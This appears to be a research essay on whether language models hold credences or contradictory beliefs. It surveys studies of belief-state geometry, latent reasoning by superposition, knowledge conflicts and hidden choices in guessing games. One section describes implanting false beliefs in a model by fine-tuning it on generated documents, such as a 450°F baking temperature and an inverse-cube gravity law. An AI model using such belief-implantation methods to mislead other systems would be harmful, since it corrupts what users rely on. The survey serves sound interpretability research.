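Suppose two coins look identical, but one lands heads 80% of the time and the other only 20%. Someone picks one at random and keeps flipping it. Your credence that it is the first coin starts at 0.5. If the first flip is heads, Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second heads raises the credence to 0.94, and a tails after that brings it back to 0.8. If c is the current credence, the probability that the next flip is heads is 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c):

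| Flips so far | Credence in the first coin | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.8 | 0.68 |

A program trained only to predict flips is never told which coin is in use, but it can't predict well without something equivalent to the middle column.

Here the program only needs to count heads and tails, but counting isn't enough if the hidden state can change. Suppose there is a 10% chance between flips that someone swaps the coin for the other one. Heads, heads, tails and tails, heads, heads have the same counts, but the credence that the latest flip used the first coin is 0.56 after the first sequence and 0.84 after the second. The program therefore has to update its credence after each flip. Processes like this, with hidden states that change at random and affect what an observer sees,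 are called hidden Markov models.

### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from such processes. Their main example has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. At any moment, an observer who knows the rules has a credence in each state, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because the three credences sum to 1, each set can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal credence in all three.

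Each new letter moves the point by that letter's fixed rule. Applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This pattern makes a good test because a model is unlikely to produce it by accident.

For every input sequence, the researchers calculated the ideal observer's credences and recorded the 64 numbers in the model's residual stream after the last layer. They then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants k that best fit

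credences ≈ W × activations + k

When they plotted the credences that this formula read from the activations, the fractal appeared.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce almost any shape, so the researchers ran several controls. The pattern emerged gradually over training, so the network's design alone did not produce it. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the credences among the inputs, the regression placed every input near the centre of the triangle.

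An experiment with a second process showed that the activations contain more than the next-token probabilities. The process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help an observer predict the second, but the observer must remember it to predict the third. The model's activations distinguished such cases, where the next-token probabilities are the same but the observer's credences differ. Distances between the ideal observer's credences accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. The researchers found the whole pattern only when they combined the activations of all layers.

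These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues also say they did not test whether the model uses the encoded credences for Bayesian updating.

Each of the ideal observer's updated credences depends on the previous one, as Simplex, the research organisation where Shai works, notes in a 2025 progress report. But a transformer processes all the positions of a text in parallel, so a layer can't wait for the finished credence from the position before. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the intermediate activations form fractals that resemble the ideal observer's but don't match them. They traced these fractals to a restricted form of belief updating that a transformer can perform.

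### Several hidden variables

Real text depends on many hidden variables, such as the topic, the speaker and the language. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Storing a credence for every combination takes 242 dimensions, because the credences sum to 1, so the last one follows from the others. Storing separate credences for each variable takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

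In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained models on five independent hidden processes of this size. Each token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data showed how to separate them. The models ended up using about 10 dimensions, with a separate and roughly perpendicular set for each process, even when they had room for all 242.

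Storing a separate credence for each variable loses nothing if the variables are independent, but it can't record correlations between them. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, the models still started with separate credences, which made their predictions worse. The models added dimensions only later in training. A model that stored its credences about the capitals of Australia and Turkey separately would lose the correlation between them, unless it also stored a credence about who is speaking. That correlation distinguishes a mixture of characters from separate doubts about each capital.

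### Models of ordinary text

Nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so researchers have had to test the idea on natural text indirectly.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering its activations along one of eight directions, which served as the hidden variable. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the steering moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone. An ideal observer with access to the steered Gemma model assigned a probability to each direction. A probe on the new model's activations explained 49% of the variation in those probabilities. It identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

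Much of this success didn't depend on learning how the variable moves. Jerpelea trained a control model on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven directions, and a probe on that model still reached 41% on the ring documents. The two models did equally well before the variable's first change, when knowing the ring doesn't help. The 8-percentage-point gap between them is therefore the best evidence that the model combines new evidence with what it inferred earlier, rather than just recognising the style of the last few words.

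*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on real text, for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle, as credences over three hidden states would. A group can also fill a triangle because each of its features responds to a different kind of context. Levinson therefore checked whether a text's position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of texts, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

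Levinson could test steering on only one of the five groups, because the meaning of the corners in the other four wasn't clear enough. The corners of this group seemed to stand for the first, second and third person. Its steering score was 0.419, but one of the random groups reached 0.358. It passed the prediction test on texts near the corners but failed on texts in the middle, where a model's activations would be if it were weighing several possibilities. The group may simply mark grammatical person. Levinson calls the results preliminary.

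The clearest result from a large pretrained model comes from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), in which Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the curve. Its activations moved along one smooth, curved path as the mean changed and along another as the spread changed.

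The researchers gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched the mean to 700. The model's predictions soon centred on the new mean, but they were too widely spread for about another 300 tokens, as one would expect of a predictor temporarily uncertain about the distribution of the numbers.

Sarfati and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether the predictions would change. Moving the activations in a straight line from the pattern for 300 towards the pattern for 700 eventually produced predictions centred on 500, but with too wide a spread. Moving them along the curved path kept the spread much closer to its correct value. So the activations shape the predictions, and the average of two activation vectors need not encode a belief halfway between the beliefs those vectors encode.

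Most of the spread in these predictions is aleatoric, though, because the numbers are random. Only the extra spread after the switch clearly reflects ignorance. The experiment still shows that one vector can represent a distribution.

### One credence over exclusive options

All of these experiments tested for a single coherent opinion. The two coins are mutually exclusive possibilities, and so are the three hidden states. A vector that encodes credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three states therefore represents uncertainty rather than three conflicting beliefs.

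However, the method can't rule out contradictions. When a regression with a constant term is fitted to credences that always sum to 1, its outputs also sum to 1, whatever the activations contain. The evidence for coherence is that the individual readings match an ideal observer's coherent credences. If the model also had a conflicting credence elsewhere in its activations, the probe would not reveal it.

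### Reasoning in vectors

When a model reasons in writing, only the token it selects at each step becomes its next input. That input omits the probabilities of the other tokens, although the model can still attend to its earlier activations. Latent reasoning feeds back a vector instead of a selected token, so the model could in principle carry several candidates forward.

Hao and colleagues introduced one such method, Coconut, in 2024. It uses the model's last-layer vector directly as the next input. The model has to learn to reason this way, so training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with vectors, one at a time, until no written steps remain.

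Soft Thinking, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, needs no training. It averages the input vectors of the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the next token would be "Canberra" with a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" with 0.4, the next input is

0.6 × vector for "Canberra" + 0.4 × vector for "Sydney"

### A whole search in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that vectors like Coconut's can hold many candidates at once. In the search problem they studied, a prompt lists one-way links between points and names a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which can be reached. For example, the links might be A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, with A as the start and D and F as the destinations.

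In their construction, the vector after c steps is the sum of the vectors of all points within c links of the start, rescaled to a length of 1:

start: A
after one step: (A + B + C) / √3
after two steps: (A + B + C + D + E) / √5

A transformer with two layers is enough. The first layer gathers the two ends of each link in one position. The second layer attends from the current vector to every link that starts at a point the vector already contains, and adds the point at the other end to the vector. A final operation removes small weights on other points and makes the remaining weights equal again. The model then compares the vector with both destinations. D has a weight of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and F has a weight of 0, so the model answers D.

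The number of steps is at most the longest distance between any two connected points. With the best known method for written reasoning in a model with a fixed number of layers, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of points. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, so the advantage might be smaller than it looks. The proof gives every token a direction perpendicular to all the others, so it doesn't rely on feature superposition, which is the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

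Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on problems of this type, which need three or four steps, and it answered nearly all of them correctly. A two-layer model that wrote out its reasoning got about 75% right, and a 12-layer model that did so got 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The trained model's vectors resembled the sums in the proof, except that the weights were unequal. Points that the search had just reached had larger weights than earlier ones, and points on the correct route had the largest.

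The training examples showed only the correct route at each step, so they did not explicitly teach the model to keep the alternatives. When the researchers instead trained a model to output a random point at the right distance, it also learned to favour the correct route.

### Do pretrained models keep the alternatives?

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether larger models do the same. To test Soft Thinking, they ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on 500 mathematics problems. Every 50 steps, they replaced the mixed input with the vector of its most probable token alone and compared the activations. The activations were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, and predictions read with the logit lens became nearly identical within the first few layers.

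However, the mixtures were close to single tokens on average, with an entropy of 0.18 nats (0.26 bits), about that of a 95.5% to 4.5% split between two tokens. When the model did spread probability over several tokens, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions, which have little to do with alternative solutions. The researchers therefore also tested mixtures that gave the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight, and the representations still became almost the same as those for the top token alone by the middle layers.

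Pythia-1B, a base model, lost the mixture later. When it received equal mixtures of random tokens, the entropy of its logit-lens predictions stayed high through most of the network and fell sharply only in the last layers. The entropy never fell in an untrained copy, and the drop grew gradually across checkpoints saved during training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the next token teaches a model to commit to one token. The logit lens doesn't show everything in the activations, though, so traces of several inputs might remain.

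Soft Thinking didn't solve more problems than ordinary written reasoning, although we might expect it to if it explored several solutions. QwQ-32B got 97.1% of the mathematics problems right with ordinary written reasoning, 96.8% in the best run with probability-weighted mixtures of tokens, and 94.0% with equal mixtures of three tokens.

For Coconut, the researchers removed the latent steps altogether to see whether the model needed them. They used search problems like Zhu and colleagues' and compared pretrained models that had learned Coconut through further training with small models trained on the task from scratch:

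| Model | Accuracy with latent steps | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, pretrained | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, pretrained | 100% | 100% |
| 2 layers, from scratch, one run | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 2 layers, from scratch, average of three runs | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 layers, from scratch, average of three runs | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 layers, from scratch, average of three runs | 83.4% | 67.9% |
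| 12 layers, from scratch, average of three runs | 71.7% | 54.4% |

GPT-2's latent vectors indicated the final answer from the start, with no sign of a search, so the model had apparently taken a shortcut by computing the answer while processing the question. In the two-layer model, the correct next point had the highest probability at each step, but other neighbouring points also had substantial probability.

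The drop to 13.8% overstates how much information the latent steps carried. Guessing between the two destinations without knowing the links would be right half the time, so the model must often have named something else. It was trained to name the first point on the route after one latent step, the second after two, and so on, so without latent steps it may give an early point instead of the destination. The average over three runs is also much higher, at 30.9%, and the four-layer results varied widely between runs.

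The comparison also doesn't prove that pretraining destroys the ability to search in parallel, because the small models worked on a simplified version of the task, with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, and learned from different targets. Small models that first learned to write out their reasoning and then switched to Coconut still kept several candidates, so some training on written steps doesn't rule out parallel search.

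Width mattered more than depth. With about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer model with 768 dimensions scored 96.0%, while a 12-layer model with 320 dimensions scored 72.4%. This fits the idea that the vector stores many points at once, since a wider vector has more room for them.

### Counting parallel paths

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* that a pretrained model can learn to follow about three to four lines of reasoning at once. Their method makes each latent reasoning step a weighted mixture of token vectors, as in Soft Thinking, but trains the model on what each mixture should contain. On four sets of school mathematics problems, a Llama model with a billion parameters averaged 55.8% with about 10 latent steps per problem, compared with 53.8% with about 57 tokens of written reasoning.

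To count the paths, the researchers had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem. They measured how much probability the latent steps gave to the tokens of each solution and converted these scores into shares that sum to 1. The number of paths is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

number of paths = exp(−Σ share × ln share)

Four solutions with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 count as 3.6 paths, and four equal shares count as 4.

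Solutions to the same problem tend to use the same numbers, which inflates this count. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One solution computes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and then 9 × 2 = 18. Another computes 3 + 4 = 7 and then (16 − 7) × 2 = 18. A latent step that gives probability to 16, 3 and 4 supports both solutions, even if the model is following only one. The formula also measures only how evenly the support is divided, not how strong it is. If the latent steps gave no probability to any of four solutions, they would get equal shares and count as four paths.

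Deng and colleagues measured how far the content of the latent steps overlaps with several solutions, while Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether the model needs its latent steps at all. Deng and colleagues don't report a test that removes the steps. The steps probably help their model answer correctly, because another method that trains the same Llama model to answer without any reasoning steps averaged only 24.6%. But a model can need its latent steps without using them to explore several solutions. A more direct test for exploration would be to delete one candidate from a vector and check whether the model stops pursuing it.

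Deng and colleagues agree that Soft Thinking without training doesn't explore in parallel. They cite a 2025 analysis by Wu and colleagues, which found that Soft Thinking behaves much like always choosing the most probable token. The results are compatible if parallel search is possible but depends on how a model learned to reason. The best evidence for parallel search so far comes from small models trained from scratch on search problems.

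### Candidates and assertions

Even when a vector holds several candidates, they are not contradictory beliefs. In the search problems, A has links to both B and C, so "B can be reached" and "C can be reached" are both true. Even if only one of them leads to the destination, holding both in the vector doesn't mean the model represents both as leading there. Similarly, Deng and colleagues' alternative solutions are different ways of reaching the same correct answer.

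The vectors in Zhu and colleagues' proof can't represent the contradiction that D both can and can't be reached, because each point has only one weight. The weight is above zero if the search has reached the point and zero if it hasn't.

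## What happens when a model has learned conflicting facts

A model may learn facts in training that contradict one another, unlike the candidates it carries through a search, which are compatible. Some conflicts come from errors in the training data. Others arise when developers teach a deployed model about something that has changed since its original training, a practice that *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes as routine. If a single model can hold contradictory beliefs, models that have learned conflicting facts are a good place to look for them.

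### Two biographies of one person

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) invented 2,000 people so that they could control exactly what a model had read about them. They wrote a short biography of each person and, for 1,000 of them, a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and finance at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. A model was unlikely to have seen these nonsense names before, and the first token was enough to tell them apart.

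The researchers trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on all 3,000 biographies, and a second copy of each on only the 2,000 original biographies, which contain no conflicts.

The models learned both versions. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, gave the two conflicting answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, while the copy trained without conflicts gave an average of 0.66 to the only answer it had seen. When the researchers worded the prompt in five ways, GPT-2 XL ranked each of the conflicting answers first at least once for 49% of the people. For the other three models, the figure was 65% to 69%.

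Within a single prompt, probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 look like ordinary uncertainty. Rewording the prompt has the effect we would expect if the model had stored two conflicting facts, but small changes in a prompt can also change the top answer when two answers are nearly tied. Some of the biographies also don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can study economics at one university and finance at another. A test for contradictory beliefs would have to state that Cavalli attended only one university, then ask about each university in the same conversation and check whether the model answers yes to both.

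To find where the conflict appears, Pham and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and measured the entropy of the predicted next token. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell in the same way in both copies until about layer 40 of 48. It then kept falling towards 0 in the copy without conflicts, but rose in the conflicted copy towards 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

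Pham and colleagues infer that the model forms a prediction early and that the competing fact affects it only in the last layers. However, low entropy doesn't show which token was most probable, and the logit lens shows only part of what the activations contain, so both facts may have been present earlier.

### Flipping the answer

The researchers then tested which parts of the model decide between the two facts. They took the people for whom the conflicted copy gave the answer from the second biography. At the end of the prompt, they replaced some of its attention outputs with those of the conflict-free copy, which had learned only the first answer. In one version, they patched all the attention in the single most effective layer. In another, they patched 30 attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, chosen from any layer. They repeated both tests with facts about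 real people, places and events, some of which they had replaced with false ones in the training texts. This is how often patching changed the answer to the first fact:

| Model | One layer, invented | One layer, real | 30 heads, invented | 30 heads, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
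| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

Real facts were harder to flip in every model, probably because the models had already met the same names in many other texts.

Since this kind of patching brings in the answer from another model, it can't show that the conflicted model was processing both facts. Another test used only the model's own activations. The researchers ran the model once, saved the outputs of the 30 heads that contributed most to the losing fact, and ran it again with those outputs amplified. The losing fact then won in 84% to 99% of the invented cases and 48% to 78% of the real ones. This suggests that the model computes some support for both facts in a single pass. A useful control would be to amplify the heads that favour a university from neither biography, because enough amplification might make any university win.

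Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that settle conflicts across different people or subjects. They patched the heads that ranked among the most important for at least half of the people or subjects, but this flipped the answer in only 5% to 52% of the invented cases and 3% to 29% of the real ones. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts, and that the answer comes from whichever circuit the prompt activates more strongly.

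Their own results show that these circuits would have to overlap. When they took the 30 most important heads for each fact and excluded those that mattered for both, only 7 to 14 heads remained on average for invented people, and 5 to 11 for real subjects. A shared head might help retrieve both facts, or it might only make university names more likely in general. The experiments also left out the MLP, the other main component of each layer, which earlier research links to the recall of facts.

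### Training a model to believe something false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when new training contradicts something a model already knows. For each false claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that treated the claim as true. One set gave 450°F instead of 350°F as the usual temperature for baking a cake. Another described gravity as following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

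For all but the most implausible claims, the new fact seems to have replaced the old one rather than coexisting with it. The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claim and the original fact. They counted a success only when the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. High success rates therefore mean that the probe rarely classified both as true.

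In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes trained to find any remaining difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine facts could still identify most of the falsehoods. The difference might be a trace of disbelief, or it might reflect the style of the generated documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

The gravity claim produced the clearest conflict in behaviour. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when researchers asked it to find errors in a text stating this law, it correctly identified the law as false. These responses came from different prompts, so they are evidence that the model stored both laws, but they don't show it contradicting itself within one context. Asking for errors also implies that the text contains some, which may be enough to make the model recall the original law.

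Sometimes a model mentioned both versions of a fact in one context. After training on the false baking temperature, Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, but then chose 450°F.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

A prompt can also contradict what a model learned in training. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, give the example of a search engine whose language model repeated a forum joke in 2024 as advice to put glue in pizza sauce. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict from those within a model's memory or within the prompt.

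Models usually follow the prompt when it contradicts a fact they have learned. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models did so at least 94% of the time when the prompt presented a single source, even if they were fairly certain of the learned fact.

How a prompt presents a claim strongly affects whether a model follows it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B false claims about the colours of things. The model followed claims such as "The grass is definitely purple" 90% of the time, but only 14% when the prompt called the same claims unverified rumours.

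The researchers used prompts whose claims agreed with the model's memory to find directions in activation space that separate confident from doubtful wording. They then swapped the values along these directions between the confident and doubtful versions of each false claim. The swap reduced the difference in how often the model followed the two versions by 68% in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. Because the swap affects both versions, the rate for each moved on average only 15% to 34% of the way towards the other's. These directions therefore explain some, but not most, of how a model chooses between the prompt and its memory.

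In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that the same attention heads carry both facts retrieved from memory and facts copied from the prompt. They switched off individual heads in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, while it answered questions about capital cities. The prompt contained either a single false sentence or a paragraph of persuasive false evidence.

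Switching off one influential head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 after a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 after a persuasive paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads reversed their effect in this way.

Li and colleagues call the phenomenon a "superposition" of memory and context, though the term already has other meanings. These reversals show that a head's role depends on the prompt, but not that it supports both answers at once. Even if a head did, that wouldn't be evidence that the model believes both, because a head can carry information supporting an answer without the model believing it.

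A model can also go along with a claim in the prompt without accepting it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts into the instructions Qwen3-8B receives before a conversation. When the ordinary model used such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. The researchers also used a refined version of the logit lens to look for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the middle layers. In the ordinary model, these words appeared much more strongly when the instructions contained a false fact than when they did not. Copies that the researchers had trained on documents asserting the same claim did not show such an increase.

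Slocum and colleagues got a different result for prompts. Their truth probe mostly classified false claims from a persuasive prompt as true. The two studies used different models and methods, but both results could be right. The probe may have detected what was true according to the prompt, while the words about falsity reflected what the model had learned in training. A model that represents a claim in both ways isn't contradicting itself, as long as it keeps the two representations separate.

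### The dominance of each answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tracked two competing answers while a model reasoned toward a decision. For example, a prompt might claim that New York is the capital of France and then ask what France's capital is.

To test whether the activations at one layer and token contained "New York", the researchers copied them into a separate run of the same model. There they replaced the activations for "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the model continued writing. If it mentioned New York in any of several such runs, that layer and token scored 1 for New York. Otherwise they scored 0. The dominance of an answer is its average score:

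dominance = (layer–token pairs that yield the answer) / (all pairs tested)

If 60% of the pairs yield Paris and 20% yield New York, Paris leads by 0.40. The main results cover about a quarter of the layers and only those tokens where at least one of the two answers appeared. These are the median leads of the correct answer for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, where a negative number means that the false answer was ahead:

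| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A bare mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
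| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Part of the effect could come from salience alone. Naming New York without calling it the capital reduced the correct answer's lead by 0.11 in Gemma and 0.12 in Llama, while claiming it was the capital reduced the lead by 0.80 in Gemma and 0.40 in Llama. Naming the city accounts for about 14% of the drop in Gemma and 30% in Llama.

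The rest of the drop may come from the model considering the false answer rather than believing it. A model can ignore the remark that New York is a city, but it has to consider a false answer to the question, even if only to reject it. In 64% of cases where a model rejected the false answer, that answer was still strongly present during the reasoning. A better control would have the model discuss New York at length as a wrong answer.

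Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as the representation of a concept that arises in response to an input, whether or not the model holds it to be true. By this definition, a model that represents both Paris and New York has two competing beliefs, even if it has never treated New York as the capital. Hofweber and colleagues consider a false belief a mistake, but merely representing New York is not a mistake.

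These representations influence the answer. At every tenth token of the reasoning, the researchers added activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. They tested factual questions and questions about what a pronoun refers to. Depending on the model, the task and the answer, this moved the gap between the two answers' logits in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

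However, a shift in the logits often leaves the answer unchanged. A slightly stronger intervention flipped the final answer in 28% of cases, compared with about 5% for random noise and 7% for unrelated activations.

### Conflict between two dominant answers

The researchers also defined a conflict score for each token, where d₁ and d₂ are the dominances of the two answers at that token:

conflict = d₁ × d₂ × (1 − |d₁ − d₂|)

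The conflict score is high only if both answers are strongly and about equally present. Dominances of 0.8 and 0.8 give a score of 0.64, while 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.064.

Two dominances of 0.9 would give a conflict of 0.81. Dominances are not credences and need not sum to 1, so these two do not contradict each other the way credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.9 in its negation would. For example, a model processing the words "Paris, not New York" could have high dominances for both cities while holding a coherent opinion.

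Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the score to study how Llama responds to instructions about what to do "in case of conflict". When told to trust the user, Llama gave the user's false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict cases. When told to trust its own knowledge, it gave that answer in 11% and 7% of cases, respectively. Llama followed each instruction more often when the conflict score was high, which the researchers take as a sign that it may monitor its own conflicts.

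To test this, they raised the conflict score by adding activations for both answers, using only cases in which Llama had originally answered correctly. The intervention changed the answer in 10.3% of cases when Llama was told to trust the user, but in only 1.4% when it was told to trust its own knowledge. The researchers argue that the intervention itself can't explain this difference, because it was the same under both instructions. But telling the model to trust the user already moves it closer to the user's answer, so the same intervention would change more answers even if nothing in the model monitored conflict.

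### A character's false belief

To follow a story about someone who is wrong, a model has to represent a claim and its opposite without confusing them. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied how models with 7 to 14 billion parameters do this. In a typical prompt, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. Given a few worked examples, the models usually answered "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the real cup.

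The researchers first looked for a small set of directions in the activations that controls the answer about Anna's belief. When they swapped the values along these directions between two prompts, the answer changed to the colour from the other prompt. The same directions also controlled the answer about the cup's real colour, with 87% to 95% of the effect. This "value slot" holds a colour, but it doesn't determine whether the colour belongs to Anna's belief or to reality.

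The slot also handles beliefs the model has to infer. Suppose Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. Carol should think the cup is blue. When the researchers changed whom Carol had seen, the model's answer about her belief changed in about 99% of cases.

Another set of directions, at the end of the question, selects which colour the model reports. Steele and colleagues call it a router. When they copied the router's values from a prompt about someone's belief involving a different object and colour, the model's answer changed every time from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. If those values had carried a colour, the model would have named the other object's colour.

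One router selects the character's belief, and another selects reality. The model appears to use both in its ordinary processing. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy about the character's belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

The prompts were short and formulaic, and nearly all were about colours, so models may use other mechanisms for real stories. Still, the experiments explain how a model can represent the cup as blue and as red without believing a contradiction. It would hold contradictory beliefs only if it also treated both colours as real.

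## Whether a model has settled on an answer before giving it

The prompts about Anna stated both colours, so the model only had to keep them apart. In a guessing game such as twenty questions, the model's choice appears nowhere in the conversation until the model reveals it. Shanahan and colleagues use this game to illustrate their view that a chatbot maintains many characters at once. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object, such as a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a saucepan instead, and both objects fit all its earlier answers.

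A person who had thought of a teapot would name it both times. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose an object. Every object that fits its answers so far is still possible, and each new answer rules some out. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model's activations represent those objects.

### What the transcript fixes

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens it has read, and the only random step is drawing the next token. Chat services often store the activations of earlier tokens to save computation. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that these stored activations contain nothing the service couldn't recompute from the text. Any choice the model has made but not stated must therefore be determined by the transcript, so two conversations with identical text must contain the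 same choice.

Regenerating the last reply leaves the earlier text unchanged, so if one reply says "teapot" and another says "saucepan", they can't both be accurate reports of a stored object. A single mismatch could be a chance error, because a model that has stored "teapot" may still give "saucepan" a small probability. But chance error is a poor explanation if the replies name many different objects.

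Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers across all ten. When the instructions named the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. So they can keep a secret and report it if it is in the text.

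A model could still choose silently by settling on option 7 whenever it reads this particular prompt, and later tokens could retrieve that choice through attention. Shkolnikov's argument rules out only choices that differ between runs with identical text. The evidence that these models made no choice at all comes from their scattered answers.

### Ten probabilities that should sum to 1

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the game into a numerical test. The user asks a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and the model's reply states that it has. The user then asks, for example, whether the number is 7. The researchers asked about each number 200 times, always in a separate run.

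Let c(i) be the probability that the model chose the number i before it read the question. An honest model answers yes to i only if it chose i, so

P(yes to i) = c(i)

The model chose exactly one number, so the ten values of c(i) sum to 1, and therefore

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

The sum is 1 whether the model always picks 7 or picks all ten numbers equally often. This assumes that the model answers honestly and that its choice doesn't depend on which number the user asks about.

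Of 17 models, 11 had sums below 0.05 because they answered no to almost everything. The others ranged from 0.205 for o3-Mini to 1.195 for Llama 3.1 405B. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a sum of 1.085, which looks like a pass. This is how often it answered yes to each number, starting with the most frequent:

| Number | Share of runs answered yes |
|---|---|
| 7 | 60.5% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 8 | 12.5% |
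| 4 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 9 and 10 | 0.5% each |
| 1 and 2 | never |

These figures fail a stricter condition. The text before the question was the same in every run, so any stored choice was the same too. An honest model with a stored choice would always answer yes to that number and never to the others. The sum also seems to be near 1 partly by luck, since the same model's sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

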